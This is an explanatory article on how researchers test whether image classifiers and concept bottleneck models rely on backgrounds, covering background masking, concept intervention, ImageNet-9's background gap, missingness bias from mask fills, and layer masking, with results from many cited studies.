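# Background masking and concept intervention as tests of what a vision model relies on

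## What do background masking and concept intervention test?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the species of the bird in it. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its labels match the ones people gave to a large set of example pictures. Training rewards only correct labels, so a network can learn to get them from parts of the picture that no one intended it to use.

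Background masking and concept intervention test what a trained network's answer depends on. In background masking, a researcher removes the pixels around the object and measures how much the predictions change. Concept intervention works only on classifiers that first predict attributes people have names for, such as "white crown", and then compute the label from those attributes. The researcher replaces a predicted attribute with its true value and checks whether the label changes accordingly.

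### A gull at sea

Suppose a classifier has to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and one photograph shows a gull over open water. The bill and plumage would justify the label "waterbird", but the sea fills most of the frame. Waterbirds and sea appear together so often in bird photographs that a network could label the gull correctly from the waves alone. Training does not penalise this, because the label is still correct. Relying on the background causes errors only when the bird and background don't match, as with a gull in a car park or a woodpecker over a lake.

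The sea in this picture is nuisance context, meaning image content outside the object (or the part of it in question) that should not decide the answer, though it may correlate with it. What counts as nuisance context depends on the task, since the water is legitimate evidence for a classifier that sorts harbour scenes from farm scenes. The link between sea and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation is real in the photographs at hand.

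Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, put this into a formula. Let $y$ be the label, $z$ the nuisance and $x$ the picture. They consider a family of datasets $D$ that all have the form

$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid z, y).$$

The factors describe how common each animal is, what scenery each animal appears in, and what a given animal in given scenery looks like. Only the middle factor has the subscript $D$, so the datasets differ only in what scenery each animal appears in. In their example, people mostly photograph cows on grass and penguins near snow. Each dataset has only one $p_D(z \mid y)$, so no amount of data from it can show that the link between animal and scenery would break elsewhere. Showing that requires a second dataset or an experiment that deliberately breaks the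 link, such as background masking.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, deliberately created the gull problem. They cut birds, including gulls, out of their photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land; only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way labelled 97.3% of the test pictures correctly, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in the training set. On its worst combination, it scored 60.0%, where random guessing would score 50%.

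### What a mask is

Cutting a bird out of a photograph requires a segmentation mask, which marks each pixel that belongs to the object. A mask is more precise than a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses the object, because a box around a gull with spread wings also contains a lot of sea. Some image collections come with masks. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) used masks from ImageNet-S, which provides them for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Where no masks exist, researchers estimate them. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) used bounding boxes and GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates which pixels belong to the foreground.

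Given a mask $M$, background masking is simple to write down. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, define the altered picture, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\tilde{x}(p) = \begin{cases} x(p) & \text{if pixel } p \text{ lies in } M,\\ \phi(p) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\phi$ is the fill: grey, black, a blur, or another scene. The gull stays and the sea turns grey. The fill is itself visual input, and a sharp outline against flat grey may cause errors that have nothing to do with the missing sea.

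Meivar and Avidan also distinguish background masking from mask pooling. In mask pooling, the network processes the whole photograph, and the researcher then averages the internal features at the object's position. By then the network has already mixed information from the surroundings into those features. Background masking here means changing the pixels before they enter the network.

### A classifier with named concepts in the middle

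An ordinary classifier goes straight from pixels to label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a design with a stop on the way. A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns the picture into a list of scores, one for each attribute that people named in advance. The label predictor $f$ turns that list into a label. (Hats mark predictions; $c$ and $y$ are the true concepts and label.) Since $f$ receives only the list, the picture can affect the label only through the concept scores, hence the name "bottleneck". Training requires pictures annotated with both concepts and labels, but the trained model needs only the picture.

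Most of this work uses photographs of birds. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species collected from the photo site Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on each photograph. Their markings are noisy, as one might expect when non-birders have to choose between a red belly and a rufous one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that the vote marked as present in at least ten species. As a result, the "true" concepts for a particular gull are those of its species, whatever that individual looks like.

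Given a photograph of a western gull on the sea, the concept predictor in Koh's bird model, a large pretrained image network, outputs 112 concept scores. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) lists such scores for a duck-like bird, including 1.0 for medium size and 0.0 for a "hooked seabird" bill shape. For the gull, the scores for that bill shape and for a white crown should ideally both be near 1. The label predictor is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each of the 200 species, and the species with the highest sum becomes the label. Other models use far fewer concepts. *ReCBM* (2026), a recent variant, lists only one selected concept for the western gull, the white crown.

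A toy version with two concepts and two species makes the arithmetic visible. The weights are invented:

- western gull = 1 × (hooked seabird bill) + 2 × (white crown)
- black-footed albatross, a dark-headed seabird = 2 × (hooked seabird bill)

Suppose the gull's head is in shadow, and the concept predictor gives 0.9 for the bill but only 0.2 for the white crown. The gull scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and the albatross scores 1.8, so the model answers "albatross". The error is visible in the list of concepts, where the value for the white crown is too low.

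### Where each test acts

Concept intervention changes the list of concept scores and leaves the photograph alone. The researcher replaces the crown score of 0.2 with the true value, 1, and runs the label predictor again. The gull now scores 2.9 against 1.8, so the label is correct. If a model's label depends on its concepts, entering true values should move it towards the right answer, and entering false values should move it away. A label that doesn't respond to these changes depends on something else, possibly information leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what their names describe.

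Background masking changes the photograph. Suppose the gull is in good light, with both scores at 0.9, so that the gull gets 2.7 and the albatross 1.8. The researcher fills the sea with grey and runs both functions again. If the model ignores the background, the scores should barely change. If the crown score stays at 0.9 but the bill score drops to 0.3, the model still labels the bird a gull, by 2.1 to 0.6, but the bill score depended partly on the water, unless the grey fill itself caused the drop. The label alone would not reveal this, which is a reason to record the concept scores as well.

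Concept intervention could not have found that fault. Overwriting the bill score with 1 gives the same result whether the original 0.9 came from the bill or from the waves, because it discards the concept predictor's score for the bill. Background masking cannot isolate the label predictor. If the label changes, the fault may lie in how the concept predictor uses the scenery, how the label predictor weighs the scores, or both. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, ran both tests on the same models for similar reasons, and describe intervention as testing "the other side of the bottleneck".

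A bottleneck model can still rely on the background, even though no bird concept mentions the sea, because its concept predictor receives every pixel. Koh and colleagues tested this with TravelingBirds, a variant of CUB. They gave each species its own kind of place in the training pictures (all robins against the sky, for example) and reshuffled the places for the test pictures. An ordinary network mislabelled 62.7% of the test pictures, up from 17.5% on the unaltered photographs. A bottleneck model with both functions trained together mislabelled 48.2%, up from 19.9%, so it was only partly protected. They explain this partial protection by noting that many species share a concept, so each concept appears against many kinds of place during training and is only weakly linked to any one of them. As they point out, this is not guaranteed for other concepts or backgrounds.

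Concept intervention changes a number inside the model, so it tests the model and not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may accompany severe arthritis without causing it, but correcting a model's "swelling" score can still improve its estimate of the arthritis. That improvement is evidence about how the model makes its estimate, not about what causes arthritis. Intervention also requires a model that computes its label from its concept scores. If a network predicts concepts and label side by side from shared features, editing the concept scores doesn't change the label. Background masking, by contrast, works on any image classifier.

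### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on pictures held back from training. These typically come from the same source as the training pictures, so the sea is behind the gulls there too, and relying on such correlations raises the score. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the object removed, using a nine-class version of ImageNet where guessing would give 11% accuracy. The networks still labelled around 40–50% of the original test pictures correctly.

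Newer networks trained on complete photographs also pick up this signal. Bersch and colleagues painted the object out of ImageNet pictures, and six representative models still chose the right class out of a thousand 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. When they kept the object and replaced the background with a plain fill, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on complete pictures. So the models rely mostly on the object and partly on the background, but accuracy on complete pictures doesn't show how much they rely on each.

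Concept accuracy is a less useful check on bottleneck models than it seems, because when most concepts are absent, a model can score well by marking every concept absent. In the version of CUB used by Koh and colleagues, only about one attribute in ten is present on average, so a concept predictor that did this would be right about 90% of the time. Their models reach about 97%, well above that. Huang and colleagues report 90.6% to 91.5% for three models on CUB. If their attributes are present about as rarely, that is hardly better than marking everything absent.

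Good concept accuracy does not guarantee that correcting a model's concepts will improve its label predictions. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced a three-layer label predictor with a linear one. The two versions had similar concept and label accuracy before any correction, but corrections helped the linear version less, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. In a single image from Huang and colleagues, masking the relevant parts of a green violetear, a hummingbird, raised several of the affected concept scores when it should have lowered them. Two of the four concepts shown were then wrong, but the species label was still right.

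### The other datasets

One known flaw of CUB for this purpose is that a network may already have trained on some of its test pictures. Many networks train on ImageNet first, and Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that the two datasets overlap.

AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), which Xian and colleagues collected for *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), contains 37,322 images of 50 animal classes. According to ISTA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the dataset, its 85 attribute values are given for each class, not for each image. A correction on AwA2 therefore sets a concept to the value typical of the animal, much as on CUB.

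Nuisance cues are not always in the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to predict hair colour on CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with attributes such as blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The network scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst combination of hair colour and gender. Greying out everything around the head would leave most of the cues to gender in place.

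The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study that NIAMS's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* page describes as a partnership between the National Institutes of Health and private industry. UMB Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* entry lists 4,796 participants and four clinical centres. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The label is a four-level grade of arthritis severity, and the ten concepts are findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists recorded the concepts for each knee, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. Correcting a concept on OAI therefore adds information about the particular image, which the species-level values in CUB cannot do.

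## How is reliance on the background measured?

Researchers alter the picture by keeping only the object, keeping only the background, or putting the object on another background. These tests measure different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Showing the model a gull on plain grey tests whether the bird alone is enough for the right label. Object-only retention summarizes the results as accuracy on object-only pictures divided by accuracy on complete ones. If retention is close to 1, the model can do without the background. If it is low, the model may have needed the background, or the grey fill may have caused the errors.

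Testing a network on pictures with the object removed, such as a sea without its gull, shows whether the background carries information about the label. Xiao and colleagues found 40–50% accuracy with networks trained on object-free pictures, so ImageNet's backgrounds contain a usable signal, but this doesn't show whether a network learns that signal from complete photographs. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 pretrained ImageNet networks on pictures with a white patch over the object. ResNet-18, a small network, labelled 0.89% of them correctly and one of the largest networks 5.88%, against 0.1% by chance. Even a high score on this test wouldn't prove that the background matters in ordinary use, because a network could recognise an empty sea and still rely on the bird whenever one is in view.

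Pasting a gull into a forest makes the object and background suggest different labels. This test comes closest to the failure that matters in practice, such as misclassifying a gull photographed in a car park. But the result depends on which backgrounds the researcher picks, and cutting and pasting leaves traces that can cause errors by themselves.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to run all three designs on the same photographs. They grouped 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures each. From these they made seven altered versions. They also checked the test pictures by hand and removed bad cut-outs, including those that still showed much of the old background.

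The table lists the versions. Its last column gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, trained on complete pictures of the nine classes.

| Version | Where the object was | Surroundings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | object | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-FG | object | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | object | from a picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | object | from a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
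| Mixed-Next | object | from a picture of the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | box covered with copies of a background strip | unchanged | 43.6% |

This network's object-only retention is 84.1 / 96.3, or about 0.87, so it can label most objects without any scenery. It also gets 34% to 56% right with no object, against 11% for guessing, though the silhouette in No-FG still shows the object's outline. Its accuracy is lower on random scenery (75.6%) than on black (84.1%), which suggests that both misleading and missing backgrounds reduce it.

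Training can remove much of this dependence, but it lowers accuracy on the original pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on the original pictures and another on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no information about the label. The network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.5% on Mixed-Rand test pictures, against 53.6% for the other, and only about 15% on pictures without an object. On the original test pictures, it scored 73.2%, against 86.0% for the other.

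### The background gap

The obvious measure of reliance on the background would be the drop from Original to Mixed-Rand. Xiao and colleagues use a different one, the background gap:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

A pasted picture differs from the original in more than its background. The object has rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background. Mixed-Same pictures have these flaws too, so the subtraction should cancel them and leave the effect of a background from the wrong class.

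Without the Mixed-Same control, two networks that rely on the background to different degrees can look alike. A ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet scores 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Of the total drop of 19.9 points, 13.9 occur even when the new background comes from the right class. Only the remaining 6.0 points, the background gap, are due to the wrong class of background. The ResNet-50 in the table, which trained on the nine classes alone, has almost the same total drop, 20.7 points, but its background gap is 14.3 points, more than twice as large.

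Across all the networks Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. They could not explain the difference. Training on 144 finer classes instead of nine shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, though finer classes might be expected to force a network to look at the object. Using more training pictures had no noticeable effect.

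Damage from pasting probably accounts for only part of the 13.9 points that the control removes. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a seabird can be pasted onto a forest and still count as having a same-class background. If a network relies on sea to recognize gulls in particular, that reliance lowers its accuracy on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so the gap between them doesn't measure it.

### Single images and worst cases

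The background gap is an average, so it doesn't identify which pictures depend on their backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues counted a picture as requiring its background if the network labelled the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version wrongly. For networks trained on the original pictures, that was about 35% of the test set. "Requiring" seems too strong a word, because this count has no same-class control. The accuracy of a network with the same training falls from 86.0% on the original pictures to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, so many of the 35% may be pictures that it would get wrong after any cutting and pasting.

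Matched pairs avoid this problem. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, compared each object on a same-class background with the same object on a random-class one, for 72 models. The method starts both pictures from the same blur, sharpens them in steps, and records at each step

$$r(t) = q(x^{+}(t)) - q(x^{-}(t)),$$

where $q$ is the model's score and $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ are the two pictures. If the scores still differ once both pictures are sharp, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, everything before it counts as fragility: the model reacted to the background only while the pictures were incomplete.

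These distinctions matter when two models react equally strongly on average. Among cases whose total reactions differed by at most 5%, the largest of the three components matched the model's separately measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, against 35.0% for the size of the reaction alone. The plain final difference was slightly better than the evidence component at predicting whether a wrong background spoils the answer on a complete picture (0.960 against 0.930, where 0.5 is chance). This is to be expected, since the predicted behaviour was itself a change in the final answer, so a researcher who only wants to know about complete pictures can skip the blurring.

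Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. Some backgrounds had this effect on many objects. One taken from an insect picture made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. The 87.5% is a worst case over a large pool of backgrounds, so it is a poor estimate of how often a network fails in ordinary use.

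A search like this also gives every network its own test set, so the results of different networks are not comparable. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used the same hard backgrounds for every network. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object outlines, and pasted every kind of object onto every kind of background. Li then used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing in which each kind of object gets a different background, and tested the other half on photographs that had played no part in the choice.

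Li handled damage from pasting differently from Xiao and colleagues. Li also pasted each object back onto its original background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The remaining 14 classifiers scored 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Classifiers that were weaker on ImageNet tended to lose more accuracy.

The new photographs were essential. On the photographs Li had used to choose the pairing, the drop was 7.4 points, but a lower bound that accounts for the search over 40,320 pairings was only 1.3 points. The hardest of many candidates will look harder than it is on the photographs used to select it, and this also applies to any adversarially chosen background.

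Performance dropped most for airplanes on buildings and trucks on sea, and the two drops have no obvious common cause. Sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck pictures, so a network might well have learned not to expect it there. But 37% of COCO's airplane pictures contain a building. Perhaps an airplane is hard to make out against a façade, in which case part of the drop does not come from learned links between objects and scenery.

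### Newer image classifiers

The networks in the ImageNet-9 study date from 2020 or earlier. The more accurate ones were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background changed, which looked encouraging at the time. Sehwag and colleagues found the same pattern with white and textured backgrounds.

Later models don't simply continue that trend. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) compares background gaps on ImageNet-9 for a range of models. Vision transformers (networks that cut a picture into square patches and relate the patches to one another) with advanced pretraining such as DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures, did worse than standard networks trained only on ImageNet with modern recipes. iFAM, the masking model the paper proposes, had the smallest gap, at 2.4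 points. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Some older networks trained against bias had slightly smaller gaps than their ordinary counterparts but were much less accurate on the individual versions of ImageNet-9.

Training on recombined pictures still works, and the loss of ordinary accuracy that Xiao and colleagues found may be avoidable. *ForAug* (2025) describes a training method that puts objects on new backgrounds in a controlled way. The method narrowed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds for every transformer tested, mostly by raising accuracy on the unusual ones.

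Formby, Wang and Smith built the masking into the classifier in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (August 2026). They trained two networks together, one that produces a mask for each picture and a ResNet-18 that classifies the masked picture. The masked areas are filled with random noise that has the same average and spread as the picture's own pixels. A penalty forces the mask to hide a good part of the picture. The classifier also trains on the unmasked picture, so it can classify pictures with or without the mask.

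To test the result, the researchers cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them at random onto ten scenes, such as a jungle, a beach and a city. An ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 57.2% of these correctly, and the masking model 60.0%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the ResNet-18 scored 70.2% and the masking model 68.0%. Without its mask, the masking model scored 57.3% on the swapped backgrounds, about the same as the ResNet-18. So the gain seems to come from removing the scenery before classification rather than from the classifier learning to ignore it.

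It is harder to say how much the ordinary ResNet-18 relies on the background. Its accuracy is 13 points lower on the swapped pictures, but there was no same-class version to compare with, and in the ImageNet-9 example above, most of the drop disappeared when that comparison was made. The two scores may also cover different pictures, since the swaps needed pictures with outlines. The masking model's 2.7-point advantage is more informative because both models were tested on the same pasted pictures.

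### CLIP-type models and COVAR

CLIP-type models learn from pictures paired with captions. To label a photograph, such a model turns the picture and each candidate class name into lists of numbers, then picks the name whose list is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the candidate classes.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) gives ImageNet-9 results for three models of this kind with the same architecture and pretraining data but different training objectives: InfoNCE (the one CLIP uses), SigLIP, and the paper's own, LeVLJEPA. A simple classifier on top of each model learned the nine classes from the original pictures. From Original to Mixed-Rand, accuracy fell by 17.2 points for LeVLJEPA, 18.7 for InfoNCE and 18.1 for SigLIP. Subtracting the drop on Mixed-Same leaves background gaps of 11.3, 12.1 and 11.1 points, respectively. LeVLJEPA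 has the smallest drop and SigLIP the smallest gap, but the three are too close to rank with any confidence. Gaps above 10 points still persist in 2026 models.

In *Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi object to using accuracy alone to measure reliance on the background. They first criticize CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set meant to have unusual backgrounds. CLIP mislabels 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The backgrounds could explain the difference, but the hard photographs may also differ in pose, size or species.

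To tell these apart, they developed cluster-based concept importance, which estimates what part of a picture CLIP's answer came from:

1. CLIP cuts the picture into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. An algorithm sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar numbers, which might correspond to the gull, the waves and the sky.
2. For one cluster at a time, the method blocks CLIP's summary of the picture from drawing on those patches. No pixels change, so there is no grey fill to cause errors.
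3. It records the drop $\Delta s_k$ in similarity between the picture and the label when cluster $k$ is blocked. The cluster's importance is its share of all the drops, $w_k = \Delta s_k / \sum_j \Delta s_j$.
4. A separate program outlines the object. If the important clusters lie mostly outside the outline, a wrong answer counts as background-driven.

On CounterAnimals, 6.2% of errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set were background-driven, so the extra errors on the hard set were mostly of other kinds. Across the whole benchmark, 60.4% of errors were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as jaguar and cheetah.

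Agarwal and colleagues then built a benchmark, COVAR, in which they control what changes. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place every object in 20 settings, from a desert to a living room, which gave 33,000 pictures. Flips, crops, new viewpoints and changes of size brought the total to 396,000. According to the supplementary material of *Concept Regions Matter*, 41 people rated how well the edits preserved the object, with an average of 4.86 out of 5.

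Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model, by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels (birds that live along streams). The model's mistakes also reflected the background. On railway tracks, its most frequent answers were locomotive, bullet train and freight car, whatever the object was.

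Cluster-based concept importance gives a smaller estimate of the background's effect. It classes 15.6% of this model's errors on the edited backgrounds as background-driven, up from 6.7% on CounterAnimals. The model gets 47.8% of the edited pictures wrong, so background-driven errors occur on about 7 pictures in 100, compared with the roughly 24 implied by the accuracy drop.

Part of the difference may come from the editing. COVAR has no control like Mixed-Same, in which the editing model would redraw the background but keep it typical of the object, so the drop includes any harm from the editing. The importance method may also undercount reliance on the background because, as in mask pooling, the network may have mixed some information about the sea into the gull's patches before the blocking. How serious this is depends on where the blocking happens, which the main paper describes as every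 layer and the supplement as only the last.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP-type models. Accuracy on the edited backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%, and larger models generally did better. The share of errors driven by the background did not fall as accuracy rose, and was 15.9% for the most accurate model and 14.0% for the least accurate. The researchers conclude that finer patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. Among models trained on the large DataComp-1B dataset, the share was 14.2% with small patches and 23.6% with large ones. But among OpenAI's original models of the same size, the share on this set was slightly higher with small patches, at 15.6% against 14.0%.

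Object size had a much stronger effect. When the object was smaller and the scenery around it larger, the share of errors driven by the background rose for all 18 models, to between 28% and 51%.

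## How much of the accuracy drop is caused by the mask itself?

Replacing the sea around a gull with grey removes the water but adds a large flat area with a sharp bird-shaped edge, unlike anything in most training sets. If the network then mislabels the gull, either change could be the cause. Missingness bias means errors caused by the look of the removed region rather than by the loss of its information.

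As rough bookkeeping, the accuracy lost after masking with a fill $\phi$ is

$$\text{drop}_\phi = I + F_\phi,$$

where $I$ is the cost of losing the background and $F_\phi$ is the effect of the fill. A test with a single fill measures only the sum. For example, *The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (2026) describes a test on footage of wild apes in which the researchers turned everything except the animals black. Mean average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 49.72% to 28.11% for recognising the apes' behaviour, and they concluded that the background carries a lot of information about behaviour. It may well do so, but unless the model had also trained on blacked-out footage, the blackness could account for part of the 21.6 points.

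The term $I$ is negative if the background was misleading the model, and $F_\phi$ is negative if the fill happens to favour the right answer. In the ape footage, the score for "being carried" rose by 17.88 points.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed squares of 16×16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, a few squares at a time, and compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a value at every pixel. They therefore painted the removed squares black for the ResNet. A vision transformer turns each patch of the picture into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. For ViT-S, they deleted the tokens of the removed squares instead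 of filling the squares.

With half of each picture black, the ResNet gave many pictures the same few unrelated labels, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like. The transformer's answers stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. The ResNet often changed its answer even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first, which should have made little difference. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the picture. When the transformer changed its answer, it usually chose a related class.

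The mask's own effect matters for explanation methods that hide parts of a picture. LIME, a common one, hides many random combinations of regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the answer. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly more than random choices would. They then removed the top-ranked regions and measured how quickly the answer changed. For the ResNet, it changed about as quickly whether the ranking came from its own explanation, another network's or chance. For the transformer with deleted tokens, it changed fastest with the transformer's own explanation, as it should if that explanation is accurate.

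Training on masked images reduces the accuracy drop caused by the mask itself. After Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half of the squares missing, its predictions stayed the same much longer as squares were removed, and its explanations beat random ones. But retraining produces a different network, which may rely on the background more or less than the one the researcher wanted to test.

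The mask itself also lowers transformers' accuracy when the fill goes into the pixels. When Jain and colleagues painted the squares black for ViT-S too, it did better than the ResNet but worse than it did with deleted tokens. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report that a transformer trained on brain scans correctly answered "tumor" for one scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumor in view.

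To measure the bias, both groups compare how often the model gives each label before and after masking. Sridhar and colleagues write this as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{label frequencies after masking} \,\big\|\, \text{label frequencies before masking}\big),$$

a quantity that is zero when the frequencies stay the same and grows as they move apart. It is a good alarm for the maze problem. It misses errors that cancel out, such as gulls and woodpeckers that trade labels in equal numbers, and it also rises when the removed region held real evidence.

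Sridhar and colleagues then correct the bias without changing the model. They fit a linear adjustment to its output scores so that its answers on masked pictures match its answers on the originals. This works about as well as retraining or changing the architecture, and sometimes better, which suggests that much of the bias is a fairly simple shift in the scores. Using the adjustment before a test of background reliance would be risky, though, because it learns to reproduce the answer on the complete picture and would also hide some of the real accuracy loss from removing the background.

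### Fill colour and outline

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) further separate the effect of the fill into the effects of its colour and the mask's shape. They covered ImageNet pictures with randomly placed 16×16 squares until each picture was completely hidden. A ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged from no masking to complete masking, was 0.18 with black squares and 0.24 with grey ones.

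The pattern of the squares also mattered. With black squares, average accuracy was higher (0.34) when the researchers hid the most important squares first than when they hid squares at random. If only the lost information counted, accuracy would be lower when the most important squares were hidden first. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that important squares tend to form one solid patch, while scattered squares resemble a maze.

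A mask can also reveal the object it hides, since a black patch shaped like sunglasses still suggests sunglasses. To estimate this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the main object in each picture with a mask of its exact shape, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. This kept the masked area the same but removed the recognizable shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, the whole and rearranged masks gave much closer results with black or grey fill than with a masking method designed to ignore shape. For some classes, such as T-shirts, the network was even more accurate when a mask of the object's shape covered it completely than when the rearranged mask left parts of it visible.

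The broken mask is an imperfect control because it uncovers parts of the object. The difference in accuracy between the two versions therefore reflects both the loss of the outline and the return of some of the object, so it is informative mainly when compared across masking methods, as the researchers did.

The colour of the mask can bias the result in either direction. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey, so masking them in those colours leaves a shape that resembles the hidden object and makes the network look more dependent on the background than it is. Masking a prairie grouse in black made the network look less dependent on the background, because it often predicted "black grouse".

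Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured the effect of the outline that a mask leaves behind. They tested models that identify individual jaguars by finding other photographs of the same animal. For each model, they divided the score on the background with the jaguar removed by the score on the jaguar alone. For MiewID-MSv2, a model built to recognise individual wild animals, this ratio was 0.85 when a black jaguar-shaped hole remained and 0.52 when an image generator painted vegetation over it. The ratio was higher with the hole for 14 of the 16 models tested without further training. The outline may not explain all of the difference, because the generator repainted the jaguar's convex hull (the shape of a rubber band stretched around it) and so covered slightly more of the real background.

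### Masking inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's answer to these problems is layer masking, which lets a convolutional network process only the visible part of the picture. It needs no retraining. At each layer with small filters, it works as follows:

1. Set everything in the hidden region to zero.
2. Fill a rim just inside the hidden region with the average of the visible neighbours, and repeat until the rim is as wide as the layer's filter. Without this "neighbour padding", the jump from picture to zeros would set off the filters that detect edges.
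3. Apply the layer.
4. Update the mask for the next layer. A position counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible position there.

Near the end, the network normally averages its features over the whole picture. Layer masking averages only over the visible positions, so a small object doesn't produce weak features just because it is small.

In the test with random squares, layer masking raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy to 0.58. With half of each picture hidden, the network still labelled more than 70% of the pictures correctly. Layer masking also gave the largest difference between the whole and the broken mask, which suggests that the outline influenced it least. It requires access to every layer, so it can't be used on a model that is only available through a commercial interface.

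Late masking sounds similar but does something quite different. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared it with early masking, their term for background masking. If $h$ is the main body of the network, $g$ the final classifier, $m$ the mask and $m'$ a smaller copy of it, then

$$\text{early: } \hat{y} = g(h(x \odot m)), \qquad \text{late: } \hat{y} = g(h(x) \odot m'),$$

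where $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. Late masking deletes the features at background positions, so no fill enters the picture and there is no missingness bias of the usual kind. But, as with mask pooling, the features at the gull's position may already contain the sea.

Aniraj and colleagues trained networks to recognise bird species in CUB and tested them on Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting the same birds onto scenes of water or forest. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B is a mid-sized transformer.

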